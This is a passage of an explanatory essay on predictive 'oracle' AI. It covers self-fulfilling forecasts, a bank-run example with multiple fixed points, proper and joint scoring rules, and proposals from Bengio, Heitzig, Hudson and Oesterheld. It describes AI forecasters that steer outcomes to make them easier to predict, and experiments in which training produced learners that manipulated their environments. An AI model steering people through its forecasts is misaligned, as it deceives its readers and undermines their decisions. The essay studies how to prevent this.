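The objection applies directly to the 2025 proposal to forecast a world in which the AI has no effect. Heitzig also directs it at Fornasiere and colleagues, but it seems to fit their proposal less well. They ask what would happen if the AI gave the answer q, and in that world the answer exists and can have effects. The 2026 Predictor works the same way, and Heitzig says he follows it in asking what will happen once someone has read the answer.

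Defenders of the unread-answer forecast can point out that for many questions it makes no difference whether anyone reads the answer. An asteroid's path next week is the same either way, and the turnout forecast is right if the clerk keeps it secret, because voters react only to a published figure. People may also want to know what would happen without a forecast, for instance when they are deciding whether to publish one. The 2026 guardrail needs this information too, since in one of its two worlds the Scaffold releases nothing. But it is a mistake to present a forecast of that world as a prediction of what will happen after release.

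When a forecast accounts for people reading it, several answers might each come true if released, and an AI that picks one is choosing between outcomes. Such forecasts are also harder to learn. If the town has always announced a turnout between 45% and 50%, its records don't show how people would react to an announcement of 20%. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because people only observe what happens after the answer they actually release. Fornasiere and colleagues also describe accurately evaluating their "if you were to output q" questions as an open problem.

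### Has anyone built it?

The Scientist AI is still mainly a list of requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the Predictor paper, presents the paper as a formal safety case, but no trained Predictor is reported in it. The paper states what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished method, and it leaves testing its main assumptions to later work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were building the system step by step and testing each component at increasing scales, but they gave no results. In September, Lu and Bengio still referred to the system's "design requirements" and recommended combining it with other safeguards, such as limits on which tools and networks an agent can use.

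Zhao and colleagues tested guardrails that forecast the effects of an agent's actions. But those forecasts came from ordinary language models, so the results are not evidence for or against consequence-invariant training.

Developers could run some tests on a small Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or somebody's claim, such as whether a levee is safe and whether the mayor said so. Developers could also put the Predictor in an artificial town where they know how voters react, and check whether it correctly forecasts turnout after announcements it never saw in training.

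The safety bound is harder to test. Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training losses. If researchers found many, they would know that R is not small. R could still be too large if they found none, because a search of a few thousand Predictors would probably miss a danger present in only one in a million.

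## If several forecasts would come true, which should be given?

A forecast that people act on can have more than one fixed point, so that several different answers would each come true once announced. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

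f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts comes true if printed. But the choice between them has consequences, because printing 90% instead of 10% makes a run nine times as likely.

Scoring the AI on accuracy doesn't lead it to the better outcome:

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
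|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% (comes true) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (comes true) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% (comes true) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same error. The forecast with the lowest error of all is that the bank will certainly suffer a run. It is slightly wrong, but giving it makes the outcome more predictable.

Rubi and Johannes argue that the forecasts that come true should tend to look good to their readers, because people won't usually go along with a forecast that they will do something harmful to themselves. They add that this fails when an action is sensible for each person but bad for everyone together, such as selling shares in a falling market. A bank run is another example.

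### Steering that nobody trained for

An AI might choose forecasts for their effects even if its developers never meant it to. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson lists several ways this could happen. The AI might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models whose forecasts turned out best. A model trained only on old records might start to use its influence once it has some.

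*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the effect of selection on small simulated learners. In one test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The training rewarded only the current round, so the learner was supposed to defect every time.

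With ordinary training, it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though the reward had not changed. Learners that had cooperated earlier were scoring better at selection time, so their copies spread.

This happened even when selection followed every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is already getting the extra point. One method without selection failed for a similar reason. It estimated the value of each move from past results, and because its moves tended to repeat, cooperating appeared to be the better move. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

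In another test, closer to forecasting, the learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. Ordinary training again produced honest predictions, but population-based training with many learners often produced the false prediction above 0.5.

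Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. This reduced the unwanted behavior almost to its level under ordinary training, except in some small populations, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Moving learners did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article made users more interested in its topic and could drive other users away. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed the users faster. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

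These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the learners were tiny and the researchers built the opportunity to steer into each environment. They show that a change in training method can lead a learner to steer even when the score stays the same, but they don't show how often this happens in language models. A commenter under Rubi and Johannes's essay described a test of whether language models sacrifice present performance for later gains, but the main experiment was unfinished.

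### Ignoring the effects of an answer

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-aware" if it considers the effects of its answer when choosing it, which lets it compare the worlds that its possible answers would produce. A "consequence-blind" oracle ignores those effects, treating the world as fixed and looking for the answer that fits it.

Scoring each forecast separately removes the incentive to influence or prevent later questions. But an oracle that optimizes only the current forecast can still reduce that forecast's error by announcing that a bank run is certain.

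Rubi and Johannes also distinguish between maximizing a score and truthfully reporting one's probabilities. Suppose forecasts of 80% and 30% would both come true. An oracle that minimizes squared error will announce 80%, because its expected error is 0.16, compared with 0.21 for 30%. An oracle that just reports its probabilities would not favor 80% for its lower error, although something must still determine which forecast it reports. Both oracles would do equally well on old records that their answers could not affect. Rubi and Johannes think training may favor truthful reporting because it is simpler, but they offer no experiment.

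A consequence-blind oracle may also reach a fixed point by accident. If its model of the world includes a system just like itself, it may predict that system's forecast, then the reaction to that forecast, and so on until the answer stops changing. They find this worrying because nobody knows which fixed point the oracle would reach, but they think it is probably safer than having an oracle that chooses a fixed point to achieve a goal.

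Oesterheld and colleagues recommend repeated retraining, which has a similar result. When retraining settles on a forecast that comes true, it does so without favoring the more predictable world.

The choice then depends on where the procedure starts. If the newspaper first announces a 59% chance of a run and then keeps announcing the latest probability, its forecasts will fall to 10%. If it starts at 61%, they will rise to 90%. An auditor who saw only the final forecast could not tell that a two-point difference at the start had determined whether a run was likely.

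### Better scoring rules

Another approach is to keep an AI that maximizes its score but change the scoring rule so that honest forecasts score best. Ordinary proper scoring rules rely on the assumption that the forecaster has no influence on the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

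For a yes-or-no event, the expected squared error of announcing p is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².

If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 100%, the slope of this expression must be zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½).

The left side is the error in the announced probability. On the right, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence, or how many points the true probability rises for each extra point announced. The lender whose interest rates follow its forecasts has an influence of one quarter. Its best-scoring forecast for risky applicants was 70%, which is 20 points above one half. A quarter of 20 is 5, so the forecast is 5 points too high and 65% of these applicants default.

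An honest forecast therefore scores best only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the forecast is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general version for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If people's reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never one that comes true, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

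They also prove that the error is limited. When a forecast of a yes-or-no event is scored by squared error, its error is at most the largest influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. The lender's forecasts can therefore be off by at most 12.5 percentage points.

A different rule can make this limit as small as the designers like. If the penalty for small errors grows in proportion to e^(kp), the right side of the equation becomes f′(p)/k, which shrinks as k grows. To keep the lender's forecasts within one point of the truth, k has to be 25. With that k, a small error near 75% is penalized about 270,000 times as heavily as the same error near 25%. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast high probabilities well and low ones badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance.

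When there are several fixed points, the rule also favors one end of the scale. Under the version above, the newspaper's AI would announce a chance of a run close to 90%. If the designers reversed the rule so that errors mattered most at low probabilities, it would announce one close to 10%. In writing the formula, the designers would be choosing between a sound bank and a failing one, perhaps without noticing. Someone inspecting the formula would see this only if they could work out its effect.

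With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring report will be arbitrarily close to the probabilities that result from it. The best possible bound on the error shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities, which is about the error produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

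*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating yes-or-no events. In a model that includes audits, Chan constructed a simple class of rules that discourages this manipulation.

### Forecasters scored against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rules use two or more forecasters and reward each one with the difference between its score and the average score of the others. If a forecaster steers people towards a more predictable outcome, everyone's score rises by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

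The forecasters predict the results of each action a decision maker could take, as in a decision market. A forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. A single forecaster can raise its expected score from −0.69 to −0.56 by claiming that the better plan has only a 20% chance, because the decision maker then picks the worse plan, whose outcome is easier to predict.

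Now suppose there are two forecasters, and the decision maker believes the more favorable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster gives the better plan a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%, the decision maker still picks that plan. The liar's ordinary score is −0.92 on average and the honest forecaster's is −0.69, so the liar loses about 0.22 to the honest forecaster. A forecaster who exaggerates the worse plan's chance to 60% gets that plan chosen, but also loses to an honest rival, by about 0.25.

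*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that, when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, every equilibrium leads to the best plan and an honest forecast for it. It also proves that no other kind of rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee this. Forecasts for rejected plans may still be wrong, because nobody scores them. The decision maker can fix this for some plans by occasionally choosing one of them at random, and can leave out unacceptable plans.

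Hudson tested the method in a toy simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A model trained alone became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the quality of the decisions improved. Joint scoring also removed steering that a model had already learned. Hudson names real-world data and forecasters with different information as the next problems to study.

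This remedy leaves the choice with the person who has to act, who can compare the forecasts for all the plans. It works only if the list of actions covers the ways people could react. Hudson describes a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecaster could predict a disappointing meal at one restaurant, leading the professor to order something cheap there. Listing every dish would prevent this, and the professor could search the list by repeatedly halving it, which takes about 10 comparisons for 1,000 dishes. A bank run is harder to handle because the outcome depends on thousands of depositors who read the forecast and decide separately.

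### A written rule for the choice

In the Scientist AI, the Scaffold chooses between fixed points using written rules that people can audit. Heitzig says that Bengio and colleagues suggest criteria including how well calibrated a forecast is, how closely it would match the outcome after release, and whether it carries a lower predicted probability of harm.

If the Scaffold's criterion is to minimize harm, it will announce a 10% chance of a bank run. The people who wrote the criterion have made the choice, and anyone who reads the code can see it. This is a clear advantage over a training method that settles on one answer for reasons nobody recorded. The disadvantage is that the Scaffold openly picks outcomes, so somebody must define harm. If a forecast moves customers from one shop to another, for example, the two shopkeepers will disagree about which forecast is less harmful.

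Readers of the 10% forecast also don't learn that a 90% forecast would have come true. They may conclude that the bank is sound, when it is safe only as long as they believe the forecast.

When no forecast would come true, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to release one that comes as close as possible. That forecast may still be far off. For the bridge that jams only when drivers expect it to be clear, even the closest forecast is off by 50 points.

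### Reporting a range

In a single-author preprint, Heitzig suggests that an AI should report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that people fix in advance, rather than choose a single forecast. For example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. The baseline is 40%, the chance of success if the AI gives no answer.

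A reader who receives a set may narrow it down and act on only part of it, so Heitzig requires the set to survive every such reading. If f(C) is the probability of success after people act on the set C, the answer must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The answer must contain the probability that results from each way people might narrow the set, and no other probabilities. The empty set is one possible reading, so the answer always includes the baseline.

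One rule is to report the smallest set that meets this requirement. For the startup, the set starts with the baseline of 40%, then adds the chance of success that results from announcing forecasts already in the set. Announcing 40% lowers the chance to about 31%, announcing 31% lowers it to about 23%, and announcing both leads to about 27%. Repeating this eventually adds everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points above that, such as 27%, 31% and 40%. The set never reaches 80% or 90%, because forecasts that start below 80% move down towards 10%.

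A second rule requires the set to include the baseline and every individual forecast that would come true. The smallest such set runs from 10% to 90%. This range treats the pessimistic and optimistic forecasts alike, but it tells the founder very little.

Both rules give the AI no choice about what to report, and anyone can check whether it followed them. But somebody must still choose between the rules, as Heitzig acknowledges, and that choice affects the startup. In his model, people react to the midpoint of a range, and a wide range also unsettles them and pulls the outcome towards 40%. By his formula, the founder's chance of success would be about 22% if the AI reported the first set, about 41% if it reported the second, and 90% if it announced 90%.

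The first answer is a set of scattered points, which is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers a version that allows only unbroken intervals. Under certain conditions, the answer then runs from the baseline to the fixed point people would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly announcing the latest result. In the town where turnout is 35% without a forecast and repeated announcements lead to 50%, the AI would report 35% to 50%. A clerk could use this range to decide how many ballot papers to print.

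The theorem requires that a higher single forecast never lowers the outcome, that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and that announcing a range only leads to outcomes that some single figure in the range would also produce. The startup example breaks the last condition. Announcing a single figure between 98% and 100% leads to a chance of success between 94.5% and 95%, but announcing the whole range leads to about 94.1%, because uncertainty unsettles people. A direct calculation still gives an interval of 10% to 40% for the startup, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

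Heitzig defends leaving out the 80% and 90% forecasts because a founder who starts from the baseline won't reach either by following forecasts. Leaving them out is reasonable if the founder only wants to know what to expect. But if she is deciding whether to spend money on winning over her investors, the most useful thing an AI could tell her may be that a 90% chance is possible.

### Choosing a plan when several futures are possible

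The choice among fixed points can also change how good a plan looks. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to guarantee deposits at the newspaper's bank. With the guarantee, the only forecast that would come true is a 5% chance of a run. Without it, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. Suppose also that the chance is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that readers react to a range as they would to some figure within it.

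| Method | No-plan forecast | Who makes the choice | Apparent benefit of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | 10% or 90% | Whoever sets the first forecast | 5 or 85 points |
| Scaffold that prefers less harm | 10% | The authors of its criteria | 5 points |
| Interval from the baseline | 10% to 20% | The designers who adopt the rule | 5 to 15 points |
| Range that includes every fixed point | 10% to 90% | The designers who adopt the rule | 5 to 85 points |

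Joint scoring doesn't settle which no-plan forecast to use, because the depositors' reactions are not among the regulator's options.

If the guarantee is expensive, a regulator who sees a benefit of 5 points may reject it. But without the guarantee, a rumor that convinced depositors that a run was 65% likely would push the likelihood toward 90%. Protection against that rumor may be the main reason to guarantee deposits, and of the four methods, only the widest range is sure to reveal this benefit. The Scaffold's 10% forecast is accurate and harmless to publish, but the regulator also needs to know that 90% is possible.
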